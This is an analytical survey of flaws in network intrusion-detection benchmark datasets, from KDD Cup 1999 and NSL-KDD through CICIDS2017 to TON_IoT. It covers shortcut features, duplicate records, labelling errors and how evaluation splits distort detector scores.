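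Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues (2009) overcorrected in *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* when they concluded that none of the artifacts Mahoney and Chan found affects the table. The table still describes simulated traffic, and its features retain some of that traffic's regularities.

The "service" feature is the clearest case. For each service, Al Tobi and Duncan calculated the share of records with a unique combination of duration and bytes sent each way. The share is 60% for mail and 20% for ordinary web traffic, because real sessions vary in length. For encrypted web traffic, listed as "http_443", it is 0.10%, or one record in 1,044. The share is similarly low for dozens of other services. Nearly all of these records are probably empty connection attempts from floods and scans, which would mean that the simulated users hardly ever visited an encrypted web site.

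If so, the rule "raise an alarm if the service is http_443" would work very well on the table. On a network today, it would flag most web browsing, even if attackers did nothing new. The http_443 value fits the definition of a shortcut feature, but neither Al Tobi and Duncan nor Tavallaee and colleagues tested whether trained detectors rely on it. Detectors may not need to, since a flood also leaves genuine signs of an attack, such as a large share of unanswered connections.

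The count of "wrong" fragments may be another shortcut. Fragments are pieces of a packet that a computer or router has split up, and some attacks send malformed ones to crash the victim, so the feature is a legitimate sign of attack. But Mahoney and Chan found no fragments in the simulated background traffic of 1999. If the 1998 background was as clean, the feature never raises a false alarm in the table, though it might on a real network. Light traffic probably has a similar effect on the two-second counts, which many harmless connections could raise on a busy server.

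Scripted attacks also left recognisable patterns in the data. The training data contain 53 records of password guessing over Telnet. Al Tobi and Duncan found that 40 of them have a duration of zero, 126 bytes sent and 179 bytes received, a combination that no other Telnet record in the training data has. A detector could find three quarters of these attacks by memorising those three numbers, but it would miss a guess with a longer password.

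### Faults in the conversion

Other faults came from turning the packets into features. Al Tobi and Duncan read the text of the Telnet sessions they had matched and compared it with the content features:

- The count of failed logins depends on the phrase "incorrect login". In one session the server answered "Login incorrect" twice, and the table shows no failed logins.
- One session has 7,468 "root accesses" because the user listed a directory full of files that belonged to the root account.
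- Two sessions each contain four calls to the same program, but the table counts three in one and four in the other.
- A session of nearly 17 hours has a duration of zero.
- The number of outbound commands is zero in every record of the dataset.

Such errors make a feature less useful, but they create a shortcut only if they occur more often in one class than in the other. Al Tobi and Duncan did not examine whether this was the case, and they checked only selected Telnet sessions. Telnet accounts for less than 0.1% of the training records.

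The conversion also made some attacks impossible to recognise, so the table can make a detector look worse than it is as well as better. Al Tobi and Duncan cite earlier work that found 8,054 normal connections with the same feature values as snmpgetattack, an R2L attack. No detector that reads only these features can separate them, which probably helps explain why the contest entries did so badly on R2L.

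### Duplicate records and a few enormous floods

The KDD contest scored every record separately, so a flood with a million records counted a million times, whereas the 1999 DARPA evaluation counted each attack once. Two floods, Smurf with 2,807,886 records and Neptune with 1,072,017, make up 79% of the KDD training data.

The Smurf figure is about eleven times the number of Smurf connections that the laboratory had listed for the same weeks. Al Tobi and Duncan suggest that the records may include copies, or that the number may have grown because the table treats each packet of ICMP, the protocol that carries ping messages, as a separate connection. Their byte counts favour the second explanation, because the table contains only a third of the ICMP data in the recordings, and wholesale copying should have raised that share. However, the table contains 67% more TCP data than the recordings,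 and counting packets as connections cannot explain that excess.

Most records in a flood look alike once their times and addresses are gone. Tavallaee and colleagues counted the records left after removing exact copies:

| Set | Class | All records | Distinct records | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | attack | 3,925,650 | 262,178 | 93.3% |
| Training | normal | 972,781 | 812,814 | 16.4% |
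| Test | attack | 250,436 | 29,378 | 88.3% |
| Test | normal | 60,591 | 47,911 | 20.9% |

Duplicates made up 78% of the training records and 75% of the test records. Removing them lowers the share of attacks in the training set from 80% to 24%. The duplication in the test set had been public since 1999, when Elkan reported the number of distinct test records.

Duplicate records can distort a detector's recall. Suppose a test set has ten distinct attack records and a detector catches six of them, for a recall of 60%. If one of those six belongs to a flood and appears 991 times, while the other nine distinct records appear once each, the test set has 1,000 attack records. The detector catches 991 + 5 = 996 of them, so its recall is 99.6%. A second detector that misses only the flood record catches nine of the ten distinct records, but its recall is 9 / 1,000, or 0.9%.

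Tavallaee and colleagues saw something like the second case. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, scored only 65.01% on the original test set, largely because it misclassified one very frequent record. It was the only one of their seven methods that scored higher on a test set without duplicate records.

Duplicates also cause a problem when researchers test on a random part of the training file, as many did, because a classifier can score well by memorizing records. Each distinct attack record occurs about 15 times on average. If a researcher holds back a random fifth of the file, a held-back record with one other copy has an 80% chance of a match in the training part. With 14 other copies, a match is almost certain, since the chance of having none is 0.2 to the power of 14.

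### What 21 trained classifiers got right

Tavallaee and colleagues also measured how difficult the records were to classify. They drew three random samples of 50,000 records from the training set and trained seven common methods on each, including decision trees, a neural network and a support vector machine. The 21 classifiers then labelled every record in the training and test sets.

All 21 classifiers correctly labelled 97.97% of the training records and 86.64% of the test records. A new method could therefore hardly score below 86% on the test set, which makes it hard to tell a good method from a mediocre one.

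Duplicate records explain little of the classifiers' success. With duplicates removed, 83.41% of the test records were still classified correctly by all 21 classifiers, so most of the distinct records are easy too. Shortcuts are not necessarily the reason, since a large flood is also easy to recognise on a real network. The experiment did not examine which features the classifiers used.

### How NSL-KDD was built

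In the same paper, Tavallaee and colleagues presented a repaired version, NSL-KDD. They built it in three steps:

1. They removed all exact copies from the training and test sets.
2. They sorted the remaining records into five groups by how many of the 21 classifiers had labelled them correctly.
3. They drew a random sample from each group, taking a smaller share from the larger groups. A group with 83.41% of the records kept 16.59% of its members.

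For the test set, this gave the following numbers:

| Classifiers that were right | Distinct test records | Records kept | Share of the group kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 589 | 585 | 99.3% |
| 6–10 | 847 | 838 | 98.9% |
| 11–15 | 3,540 | 3,378 | 95.4% |
| 16–20 | 7,845 | 7,049 | 89.9% |
| all 21 | 64,468 | 10,694 | 16.6% |
| Total | 77,289 | 22,544 | 29.2% |

The new training set has 125,973 records. A harder test set of 11,850 records leaves out everything that all 21 classifiers had labelled correctly.

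NSL-KDD fixed the problems it was designed to fix. One frequent record can no longer decide a score, the results of different methods lie further apart, and the files are small enough for researchers to use in full instead of drawing their own samples. That last change matters because differences between the available subsets explained several conflicting results in the literature, as *Exploring discrepancies in findings obtained with the KDD Cup '99 data set* (Engen, Vincent and Phalp, 2011) showed.

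NSL-KDD uses the same traffic and features as KDD Cup 1999, so it still has the doubtful services, the scripted attacks and the faulty content features. Tavallaee and colleagues acknowledged that it still had some of the problems McHugh had described and might not represent real networks well, but they offered it because researchers had so few public datasets.

Removing exact copies also leaves near-copies, which add almost no information. *KDD Cup 1999*, a page in the security dataset catalogue of the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, includes four consecutive Neptune records in its sample rows. The first two differ in only eight of the 41 features, all of them counts or shares calculated from recent connections.

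Al Tobi and Duncan object to removing any duplicate rows. Two rows can be identical because two different computers did the same thing on different days, and without times and addresses, nobody can tell such rows from erroneous copies. The objection is sound as a point about the records' history, but it matters less for testing a classifier, which receives only the 41 features and must give identical rows the same answer. However, removing duplicates changes the proportion of each kind of traffic, and sampling by difficulty changes it again. The false-positive rate on NSL-KDD therefore doesn't estimate the rate on any network, including the simulated one.

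The repair also added a possible shortcut. The NSL-KDD files have an extra last column with the number of classifiers that labelled the record correctly. In the 14 sample records that Fraunhofer FKIE prints, seven of the eight normal records have the value 21 in this column and all six attacks have lower values, so the rule "21 means normal" would be right for 13 of the 14. The sample is tiny, but anyone who leaves the column in by mistake gives the model information derived from the true labels.

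### Brugger's warning and the continued use of both datasets

In September 2007, before NSL-KDD existed, Brugger asked researchers to stop using the KDD Cup table. Brugger also asked the websites that distributed it to add a warning, and reviewers to criticise or reject papers that relied on it alone. UCI's current download page, *KDD Cup 1999 Data* (Stolfo, Fan and colleagues, 1999), still has no warning.

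Estimates of how common the two datasets are today depend on which papers are counted. Goldschmidt and Chudá found low use in 45 papers from leading security conferences between 2020 and 2023, and suggest that stricter reviewing there explains it. Two reviews from 2026, *Few-Shot Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* and *A systematic review of DoS and DDoS attack detection in cloud environments*, cover narrower topics and a wider range of journals and conferences. The table compares their counts for the two datasets with those for CIC-IDS2017, a newer dataset.

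| Review | NSL-KDD | KDD Cup 1999 | CIC-IDS2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldschmidt and Chudá | 3 | 1 | 13 (29% of papers) |
| *Few-Shot Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| *A systematic review of DoS and DDoS attack detection in cloud environments* | 17 | 9 | 19 |

Two other reviews also found NSL-KDD among the three most popular datasets. *Temporal Analysis Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Parlanti and Catania, 2025) covered 44 papers on detectors that take time into account, published since 2020 in well-ranked journals and conferences. *A Tri-Axis Systematic Literature Review of AI-Powered Cyber Defense* (Chizari and colleagues, 2026) covered machine learning for cyber defence more broadly. NSL-KDD is therefore still in regular use, though no longer dominant. *Hyperparameter Tuning-Based Optimized Performance Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2025)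 still uses the original table and calls it widely accepted despite its redundant records.

The reasons for using these data have changed. In 2011 Engen and colleagues wrote that researchers kept using the table because they had no better public data. That argument is now weak, because 51 of the public datasets in Goldschmidt and Chudá's survey date from 2020 or later. *IntrusionX* (2025) instead cites convenience, because NSL-KDD is small and easy to obtain, while newer datasets are large and hard to prepare.

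*A temporal-evolving adaptive learning framework*, a 2026 paper, tests on NSL-KDD and on a tenth of the original KDD Cup 1999 table. It uses the original data to allow direct comparison with earlier studies. Every paper that uses the data adds results to compare against, so this reason grows stronger even if the data are poor.

*Jev-IDS* (2026), which tests a detector on 2,000 records from NSL-KDD, makes the most careful case for using the dataset. It concedes that NSL-KDD does not reflect current traffic and uses it only to compare methods under controlled conditions. It also values the fixed split into training and test sets, with some attack types appearing only in the test set. This is a real advantage, since just 23% of the datasets that Goldschmidt and Chudá surveyed have a fixed split. But a comparison on NSL-KDD is useful elsewhere only if the detector that does better on it also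 does better on other traffic. If a method wins because it learns faster which services the simulated users never touched, it will lose that advantage on a network where people use those services.

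## 2010 to 2026: the network datasets that replaced KDD Cup 1999

By 2010 machine-learning detectors had scored well on KDD Cup 1999 for a decade, but operators of real networks seldom used them. Sommer and Paxson tried to explain why in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They argued that machine learning is better at finding activity similar to its training data than at recognising something new. A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and ordinary mail. An anomaly detector learns only from normal activity, so using one means assuming that its training data cover nearly all normal activity, which is the "closed world" of the title.

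Goldschmidt and Chudá summarise the other obstacles that Sommer and Paxson identify. Errors have worse consequences than in most other uses of machine learning, traffic varies enormously, operators struggle to tell what an alarm means, and good test data are scarce.

A testbed with scripted background activity is close to a closed world, while an office network keeps producing harmless events that nobody has recorded before. Updating a dataset's protocols and attacks therefore doesn't solve the problem by itself.

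### CICIDS2017 and its split connections

CICIDS2017, from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, was more popular than KDD Cup 1999 and NSL-KDD in all three reviews compared earlier. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021), in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, retraced how the institute had made it. The victims and attackers were on separate networks that communicated over the internet. Software agents trained on the behaviour of real people produced the background activity. The institute chose its attacks from a 2016 McAfee report on common threats and ran most of them with ready-made tools. It recorded packets for five days in July 2017, and a program called CICFlowMeter turned them into 2.8 million flows with about 80 features each. Each flow is labelled as either normal traffic or one of 14 types of attack.

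The institute also released the packets, so Engelen and colleagues could check the flows against them, a check that is hardly possible for the KDD table. They found that CICFlowMeter often split one connection into two flows. To close a TCP connection, each side sends a packet with a FIN flag to show it has no more data to send. CICFlowMeter ended the flow at the first FIN. The remaining packets, usually an acknowledgement and the second FIN, became a separate flow with the same label.

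These fragments, which Engelen and colleagues call "TCP appendices", made up 25.9% of all flows and about half of some attack classes. After the researchers corrected the program, the number of flows for password guessing against FTP, a file-transfer service, fell from 7,934 to 3,984.

An appendix contains no attack, but a classifier can still learn to recognise it. Engelen and colleagues trained a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees), which distinguished the appendices of different attacks by features such as header length and initial TCP window size. These features depend on the attack tool rather than the attacker's goal. For some attacks, the classifier recognised the appendices better than the proper attack flows, so its score fell when the appendices were removed.

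Pekar and Jozsa (2024), in *Evaluating ML-based anomaly detection across datasets of varied integrity*, object to the repair. The corrected program follows the TCP standard, but commercial flow-recording tools usually end a flow at the first FIN. Some flows in the corrected dataset also contain more than 100 FIN or RST flags (an RST breaks off or refuses a connection), which is implausible for a single connection. If an organisation's own tool splits connections in the same way, its detector will encounter appendices in use too. Appendices are still a poor basis for recognising attacks, because their features change with the attacker's software.

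### Labels from addresses and hours

The institute labelled flows by source address, destination address and time window, without checking whether they contained any attack activity. Engelen and colleagues found that most flows in two classes of web attack carried no data from the attacker, and that the botnet's controller had refused two out of three connections from infected machines. In other cases, later connection attempts failed because a flood had already brought down the server.

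They relabelled attack flows without data from the sender as "attempted", except in the port-scan class, because a scan needs no data. In their tests, they counted these flows as normal. The table gives the size of some classes and the random forest's F1 at each stage.

| Class | Flows: original / connections repaired / relabelled | F1: original / connections repaired / relabelled |
|---|---|---|
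| Botnet traffic | 1,956 / 2,208 / 738 | 0.60 / 0.53 / 0.99 |
| Web password guessing | 1,507 / 1,365 / 151 | 0.77 / 0.78 / 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 / 679 / 27 | 0.18 / 0.25 / 0.79 |
| Infiltration | 36 / 48 / 32 | 0.81 / 0.66 / 0.91 |
| Slowhttptest, a slow flood | 5,499 / 5,109 / 1,742 | 0.98 / 0.98 / 0.99 |
| Port scan | 158,842 / 159,023 / 159,023 | 0.99 / 0.97 / 0.97 |

Accuracy over all classes was 0.99 at every stage, so neither the faults nor the repair could be detected from that number alone.

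(The paper also lists 447,362 attempted flows, which must be a slip. The attack classes lose only 9,103 flows in the relabelling, and 447,362 is exactly the number by which the normal class had shrunk one step earlier.)

The botnet result rose from 0.53 to 0.99 after relabelling, but part of that rise may come from a labelling rule that is easier to learn. On the original data, the classifier used RST packets as a shortcut, so it recognised refused connections instead of botnet traffic. The new rule moved refused connections to the normal class, so the absence of RST packets became an important sign of botnet traffic. The new label also depends on whether the sender transmitted any data, which the classifier can read directly from the features.

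Whether a refused connection counts as an attack depends on the detector. Engelen and colleagues had in mind a detector that classifies each flow separately, which can't link an empty connection to a botnet. An administrator would still want an alert about a machine that keeps trying to reach a botnet's controller.

The slow flood gives better evidence of improvement. Its score hardly changed when the class lost two thirds of its flows, but the classifier began to rely on the time between packets. This feature reflects how the attack works, because Slowhttptest sends pieces of a request at long intervals.

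Another attack, Hulk, did not work at all. It is supposed to exhaust a web server by keeping connections open, but the institute's version sent requests to close them. Goldschmidt and Chudá cite a study by Catillo and colleagues that found the same kind of failure in many denial-of-service attacks from public datasets.

### More corrections, and scores that barely move

*Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset* (Lanvin and colleagues, 2022) reported further faults: duplicated packets, packets in the wrong order and attacks not labelled as attacks. Pekar and Jozsa later found that duplicates made up 3.6% to 6.1% of each day's packets. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) examined CICIDS2017 and its successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, and found errors in how the institute had run the attacks, computed the features, documented the data and assigned the labels. Liu's team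 also worked out the labelling rules and corrected them.

The effect of corrections on scores varies between studies. *Network Intrusion Detection*, an analysis that rebuilt the flows with a new tool called LycoSTand, reports large improvements for every algorithm it tested. Pekar and Jozsa trained random forests on the original data, two corrected versions by other teams and two of their own, and got consistently high scores on all five. They credit the random forest with "exceptional robustness", but warn that high scores can hide flaws in the data. Their results support the warning better than the praise, because if a classifier scores about equally well with and without the errors, its score is weak evidence that the data are sound.

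None of these repairs changes where the attacks came from. Friji, Olivereau and Sarkiss (2023), in *Efficient Network Representation for GNN-based Intrusion Detection*, counted attack flows by source address. Of the 556,556 flows they list for CICIDS2017, 554,561 come from the address of the firewall, which replaced the addresses of four outside machines with its own. A classifier could use that address to find nearly all the attacks. The institute's feature files still include addresses and timestamps, and Engelen and colleagues advise researchers to remove them before training.

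These problems go well beyond one dataset. Engelen, Flood and colleagues inspected all 67 attack classes in five datasets, including CICIDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, for their poster *Pillars of Sand* (2022). In 16 classes, more than half the flows had artifacts of the simulation or of feature extraction. In 22, more than half were so repetitive that they made classification much easier. Only ten classes had none of the problems on the team's list, which also included wrong labels, attacks that had no effect and attacks that nobody could identify.

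The team also trained a neural network to judge whether two flows belonged to the same class. In almost every class, its accuracy passed 95% after no more than 200 examples. This shows the classes are easy to separate, but a flood or scan may also be easy to separate on a real network.

### Reading the rules of a trained model

Engelen and colleagues found the RST shortcut by measuring which features mattered most to the classifier. Jacobs and colleagues (2022) developed a more general tool called Trustee. As Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bias in the Shadows*, Trustee trains a simpler model to imitate a complicated one, so that a researcher can inspect the simpler model for shortcuts. For the original botnet data, a rule that exposes the shortcut would be "if the flow contains an RST packet, call it botnet traffic", which a person who knows networks can immediately recognize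 as a description of a refused connection.

Wang and colleagues object that the result depends on the model and the explanation method, and that the simpler model isn't always easier to understand. The simple model can also imitate the original without explaining it, because when two fields always change together, it may use one while the original uses the other.

Wang and colleagues' own method, BiasSeeker, needs no classifier. It measures how closely each packet field X is associated with the label Y, using adjusted mutual information:

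AMI = (I(X; Y) − E[I]) / (max(H(X), H(Y)) − E[I])

I(X; Y) is how much knowing the field reduces uncertainty about the label, E[I] is the reduction expected by chance, and H is the total uncertainty in the field or the label. A field unrelated to the label scores about 0, and one that matches it exactly scores 1. In the earlier example, where normal records came from machine A and attacks from machine B, the source would score 1. A person then judges whether the highest-scoring fields have any sensible connection to the label.

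This ranking can miss shortcuts that depend on a combination of fields, although Wang and colleagues argue that shortcuts should appear near the top because a model can exploit only a field that carries information about the label. Suppose a team runs attacks from machine B in the morning and machine C in the afternoon, and records equally many normal flows from C in the morning and B in the afternoon. Neither the machine nor the hour predicts the label by itself, so both score about 0, but together they predict it perfectly.

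### The Mirai capture

Arp and colleagues looked for a shortcut by testing whether a very simple detector could match Kitsune, a complicated one built from autoencoders, which are neural networks that learn to compress and reconstruct normal data. Kitsune computes 115 features for each packet and passes them to 12 autoencoders, whose outputs go to a final autoencoder. It flags packets that it reconstructs badly as anomalies.

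The Kitsune dataset includes a recording of Mirai, malware that infects connected devices and makes them search for further victims. The recording covers 119 minutes on a wireless network with three PCs and nine smaller devices. Arp and colleagues plotted the number of packets over time and noticed that all normal activity seems to stop when the attack begins at 74 minutes. They suspected that someone had merged separate recordings.

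Their simple detector counts the packets in a sliding ten-second window. From clean traffic it takes the lower quartile Q1, the upper quartile Q3 and the distance between them, IQR = Q3 − Q1. It raises an alarm when the count falls outside the range

Q1 − 1.5 · IQR to Q3 + 1.5 · IQR

If the quartiles were 100 and 140 packets, the range would be 40 to 200, and a window with 900 packets would set off an alarm whatever the packets contained.

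| Detector | Area under the ROC curve | Recall at a false-positive rate of 0.001 | Recall with no false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.968 | 0.882 | 0.873 |
| Packet count | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

(The area under the ROC curve summarises recall over all possible false-positive rates, and 1 is perfect.)

The packet count did better on every measure, so a high score on this recording is no evidence that a detector needs 115 features. Arp and colleagues did not claim that counting packets would catch Mirai elsewhere, where its traffic would probably be a tiny share of the total. The comparison also does not show which features Kitsune relied on.

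High volume may be a real sign of infection on a quiet home network. The silence of the normal devices is more suspicious. If no normal traffic follows minute 74, a detector could also separate attack packets from normal ones by timestamp alone, and the recording can't be used to test whether it would pick out attack packets in mixed traffic.

### CyberFlowIoT-GICAP and its calendar

Roy and Minu found a similar problem with time in CyberFlowIoT-GICAP, the connected-device dataset introduced earlier. It has 3,617,388 flows, of which 741,907 are attacks. The recording began with purely normal traffic, followed by each attack type in its own separate period. The last column gives LightGBM's recall using only the 55 features of flow behaviour, such as sizes and timing.

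| Recording | Sessions | Flows | Attack flows | Share of attacks | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic only | – | 849,395 | 0 | 0% | – |
| Denial of service | 43 | 960,657 | 593,576 | 61.79% | 99.94% |
| ARP spoofing | 8 | 70,915 | 61,042 | 86.08% | 35.66% |
| Network scans | 30 | 130,229 | 51,155 | 39.28% | 99.92% |
| SQL injection | 6 | 105,107 | 33,814 | 32.17% | 99.97% |
| DNS beaconing | 22 | 1,072,347 | 1,611 | 0.15% | 0.00% |
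| MQTT injection | 11 | 396,914 | 486 | 0.12% | 88.56% |
| Password guessing | 6 | 31,824 | 223 | 0.70% | 92.75% |

(SQL injection slips database commands into a web request. DNS beaconing means the covert check-ins described earlier, and MQTT is a messaging protocol for small devices.)

These counts show how well the date alone predicts whether a flow is an attack. A rule that labels every flow from the denial-of-service and ARP-spoofing periods an attack, and every other flow normal, would find 654,618 attacks, miss 87,289 and raise 376,954 false alarms. Its F1 would be 0.738 for attacks and 0.915 for normal traffic, which gives a macro-F1 of 82.7%. LightGBM reached 92.58% with behavioural features.

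A model that uses both the date and the flow features can apply a different rule for classifying flows in each period. This helps most with ARP spoofing, where LightGBM missed most attacks until it had timestamps. Nearly all the flows labelled as ARP spoofing (60,880 of 61,042) came from the devices whose traffic the attacker was intercepting. These flows are largely ordinary messages that were rerouted, so their sizes and timing do little to distinguish them from benign traffic. The date is more useful because 86% of the flows in the ARP spoofing period are labelled as attacks.

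### What removing features measures

Roy and Minu's main method is feature ablation. They trained four kinds of model on all the features, retrained each without some of them, and compared the scores on the same test data. Each table cell gives the mean macro-F1 in per cent and the standard deviation over three session-disjoint splits.

| Model | All 75 features | Without 6 host identifiers | 55 behavioural features | Behavioural features and 6 timestamps |
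|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 88.36 ± 6.42 | 88.07 ± 6.50 | 92.58 ± 8.18 | 99.28 ± 0.42 |
| Random forest | 89.11 ± 6.49 | 89.09 ± 6.48 | 92.59 ± 8.18 | 97.37 ± 1.17 |
| Neural network | 88.66 ± 6.42 | 88.65 ± 6.43 | 92.55 ± 8.18 | 84.07 ± 13.03 |
| Linear model | 89.86 ± 6.42 | 89.33 ± 6.45 | 90.62 ± 7.00 | 90.62 ± 7.00 |

(The 75 features do not include timestamps.)

Removing the host identifiers lowered the scores by only 0.01 to 0.53 points, even though one machine had sent 99.5% of the attack flows outside the ARP-spoofing class. The ablation therefore provides no evidence that the models relied on that machine's address for their overall scores.

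Removing ports and protocol fields as well raised the scores by 1.3 to 4.5 points. Roy and Minu conclude that these fields make models overfit to the testbed. They may be right, but the standard deviations are larger than the gains. All four models improved, but they shared the same three splits, so their results are not independent evidence. The three more flexible models have the same standard deviation, 8.18, so the choice of sessions evidently affected the scores far more than the choice of model. The conclusion would be firmer if the scores rose on each of the three splits, but the averages don't show whether they did.

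Timestamps had a much clearer effect on the detection of ARP spoofing, where LightGBM's recall rose by about 64 points, with standard deviations below half a point. The neural network's overall score dropped with timestamps, but a single failed run may explain this. Its recall for denial of service was 72.52%, with a standard deviation of 47.57, as two runs near 100% and one near 18% would produce.

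Roy and Minu's result for DNS beaconing also rests on little data. With all features, the three flexible models had the same mean recall, 27.78%, with a standard deviation of 4.81 points. Recalls of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/3 on the three splits would give this mean and standard deviation, which suggests that the result depends on a handful of beacons or sessions. Roy and Minu say the models had memorised the attacker's address. But if every beacon came from that address, models that had memorised it should have caught most of the beacons, unless the machine at that address also sent many normal flows.

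Ablation can miss a shortcut when two fields contain the same information. If a table lists both the network address and the hardware address of machine B, removing only one changes nothing, because the model uses the other. Roy and Minu avoided this problem by removing all six identifiers together, but the remaining fields included the name of the client program and a "client fingerprint", which might still reveal the machine.

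The effect of removing a feature also depends on whether the model is retrained. Arp and colleagues tested models that identify who wrote a piece of code. Many of the programmers had pasted the same unused template into all their files. When unused code was removed from the test files only, accuracy fell by 48%. When it was also removed from the training files and the models were retrained, accuracy fell by only 6% and 7%. The original models had therefore relied heavily on the template, even though retrained models could do nearly as well without it. Roy and Minu retrained their models each time, so a small change in their table doesn't prove that a model made no use of the addresses when they were available.

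### What splitting by session measures

Comparing a random split with a session-disjoint one should show how much a detector gains from having seen other flows of the same session. Roy and Minu found that random splitting raised LightGBM's attack recall by 12.89 points with all features, 14 points without host identifiers, and 5.19 points with behavioural features alone. They attribute the gains to leakage between training and test data.

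At least one of these gains probably arises because the two kinds of split produce test sets with different mixtures of attacks. A random split roughly reproduces the proportions of the whole dataset, where 80% of the attack flows are denial of service. When whole sessions are kept together, the proportions depend on which sessions are in the test set. If those sessions contain many flows of ARP spoofing, which LightGBM mostly misses, overall recall falls even though the detector is no worse at recognising any type of attack.

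The recall figures for the separate attack types make it possible to check this. They come from the session-disjoint test. Weighting each one by its number of attack flows in the whole dataset gives

(593,576 × 0.9994 + 61,042 × 0.3566 + … ) / 741,907 ≈ 94.42%

The random split gave 94.45%. The different mixture therefore accounts for almost all of the 5.19-point gain with behavioural features, and leakage accounts for little or none of it.

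This calculation is not possible for the 14-point gain, because Roy and Minu do not give recall by attack type for that set of features. Another comparison, however, suggests that models learned some session details. Adding ports and protocol fields to the behavioural features lowered recall by 0.8 points under the random split and by 9.6 points under the session-disjoint one. These fields seem to do little harm on familiar sessions and more on new ones, although the evidence comes from only three splits.

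With behavioural features and a random split, the macro-F1 of 88.65% also obscures how serious the low precision was. A random fifth of the dataset contains about 148,400 attack flows and 575,100 normal ones, so the precision of 73.44% implies about 50,700 false alarms, or 8.8% of normal flows. A detector with that false-alarm rate would be unusable on a busy network.

Session-disjoint testing also has weaknesses. Roy and Minu kept only the 126 attack recordings whole. They split the long recording of normal traffic, which contains 30% of all normal flows, between the training and test data. The two sets also shared the same attacker machine, devices and recording periods. Some attacks had only six or eight sessions, so the result for each of those attacks depends on one or two sessions.

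Friji and colleagues tried a stricter split, in which training and test data had different attackers and different types of attack. On the network files of another dataset, TON_IoT, boosted decision trees had an F1 of 0.996 under a random split and 0.481 under the stricter one. Because both the attackers and the attack types changed, the drop can't be attributed to addresses alone. The detector still found 99.57% of attacks (its recall), but its precision was only 31.68%, so about two thirds of its alarms were false. If it had merely failed to recognise new attacks, one would expect low recall instead.

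## 2020: TON_IoT and its Windows and Linux records of memory, processes and network use

F1 fell on the network files of TON_IoT when Friji and colleagues separated training and test data by attacker and attack type. That result does not cover the dataset's host records, which show memory use, disk activity and running processes from inside computers. These records contain no source addresses, so a detector cannot learn the attacker's address from them. But their labels come from a log of when attacks ran, which can introduce other shortcuts.

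A team led by the Canberra campus of the University of New South Wales (UNSW) built TON_IoT to test security tools that use AI. Moustafa, Keshk and colleagues (2020) describe the Windows files in *Federated TON_IoT Windows Datasets for Evaluating AI-based Security Applications*, and Moustafa, Ahmed and Ahmed (2020) describe the Linux files in *Data Analytics-enabled Intrusion Detection*.

### A testbed with ten attacker addresses

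The testbed imitated a network of connected devices in three layers. The outer layer contained smart televisions, phones, light-bulb sensors and workstations. The middle layer contained virtual machines on a local server, and the third contained online services such as Microsoft Azure. The host records come from four of the virtual machines: one with Windows 7, one with Windows 10 and two Linux servers.

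Programs produced the normal activity that the two papers describe. One Linux server ran Ostinato, a traffic generator that sent packets to the other machines. The other server ran scripts that published and collected sensor readings. The two Windows machines displayed the web page that controlled the sensor system, and neither paper mentions people doing ordinary work on them.

The attacks came from machines running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that includes hacking tools. The team gave these machines ten fixed addresses, ending in 30 to 39, and launched nine types of attack:

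- scans of the network for open services
- denial of service (DoS), and distributed denial of service (DDoS) from several addresses at once
- password guessing
- injection of database commands and other harmful input into web pages
- cross-site scripting (XSS), which plants a script in a web page
- man-in-the-middle (MITM) attacks, which divert other machines' traffic through the attacker
- ransomware, delivered through a flaw in Windows file sharing
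- backdoors, which let an attacker return later

Many of these attacks targeted machines other than the ones that kept the host records. The injection and XSS attacks, for example, mainly targeted practice web applications on other virtual machines.

The sources disagree about the third number in the addresses, which is 1 in both papers and 159 on the dataset's UNSW page. Both papers also say that scans came from addresses ending in 20 to 38, ten of which lie outside the stated range. Friji and colleagues counted 19 attacker addresses in the network files. If the team labelled only traffic from the ten fixed addresses as attacks, it labelled some scans as normal.

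### What one record contains

On the Windows machines, the team used Performance Monitor, a built-in tool that regularly saves counters such as the bytes received per second, the share of time the processor was busy and the rate at which all processes together read and wrote data. The dataset has 133 of these features for Windows 7 and 125 for Windows 10. Many are totals for the whole machine, so they can show that the disk was busy but not which program was using it.

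On the Linux servers, the team used atop, a monitoring program that lists processes. Each row gives the ID, name and resource use of one process at one moment. Separate files cover disk use, memory use and process activity, such as processor time and number of threads.

| Label | Windows 7 | Windows 10 | Linux process file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 22,387 | 24,871 | 1,636,604 |
| DDoS | 2,134 | 4,608 | 71,603 |
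| DoS | – | 525 | 70,721 |
| Password guessing | 757 | 3,628 | 51,409 |
| Injection | 998 | 612 | 41,311 |
| Scanning | 226 | 447 | 38,449 |
| XSS | 4 | 1,268 | 17,750 |
| MITM | – | 15 | 112 |
| Backdoor | 1,779 | – | – |
| Ransomware | 82 | – | – |

Some classes are too small to support any conclusion. A random 30% test sample would contain about one of the four XSS records from Windows 7 and four or five of the 15 MITM records from Windows 10.

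The team also released smaller files for training and testing. The Windows files keep all the attack records but only 10,000 normal ones, which raises the share of attacks from 21% to 37% on Windows 7 and from 31% to 53% on Windows 10. When attacks are this common in a benchmark, precision measured on it is a poor guide to precision on a working computer.

### A label for each moment

The team labelled the records in the Windows files by comparing their timestamps with a timestamped log of its attacks. If a record's timestamp equals one in the log, the record is labelled as an attack of the logged type; otherwise it is labelled normal.

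The following six seconds are invented, because the Windows paper gives neither the log nor the interval between records. Suppose a Windows machine saves one record per second:

| Second | What the attackers do | What this machine does | In the log? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | displays a web page | no | normal |
| 1 | attack a web application on another machine | displays the same page | yes | attack |
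| 2 | send ransomware to this machine | starts the ransomware | yes | attack |
| 3 | nothing | encrypts files | no | normal |
| 4 | nothing | encrypts files | no | normal |
| 5 | nothing | displays a web page | no | normal |

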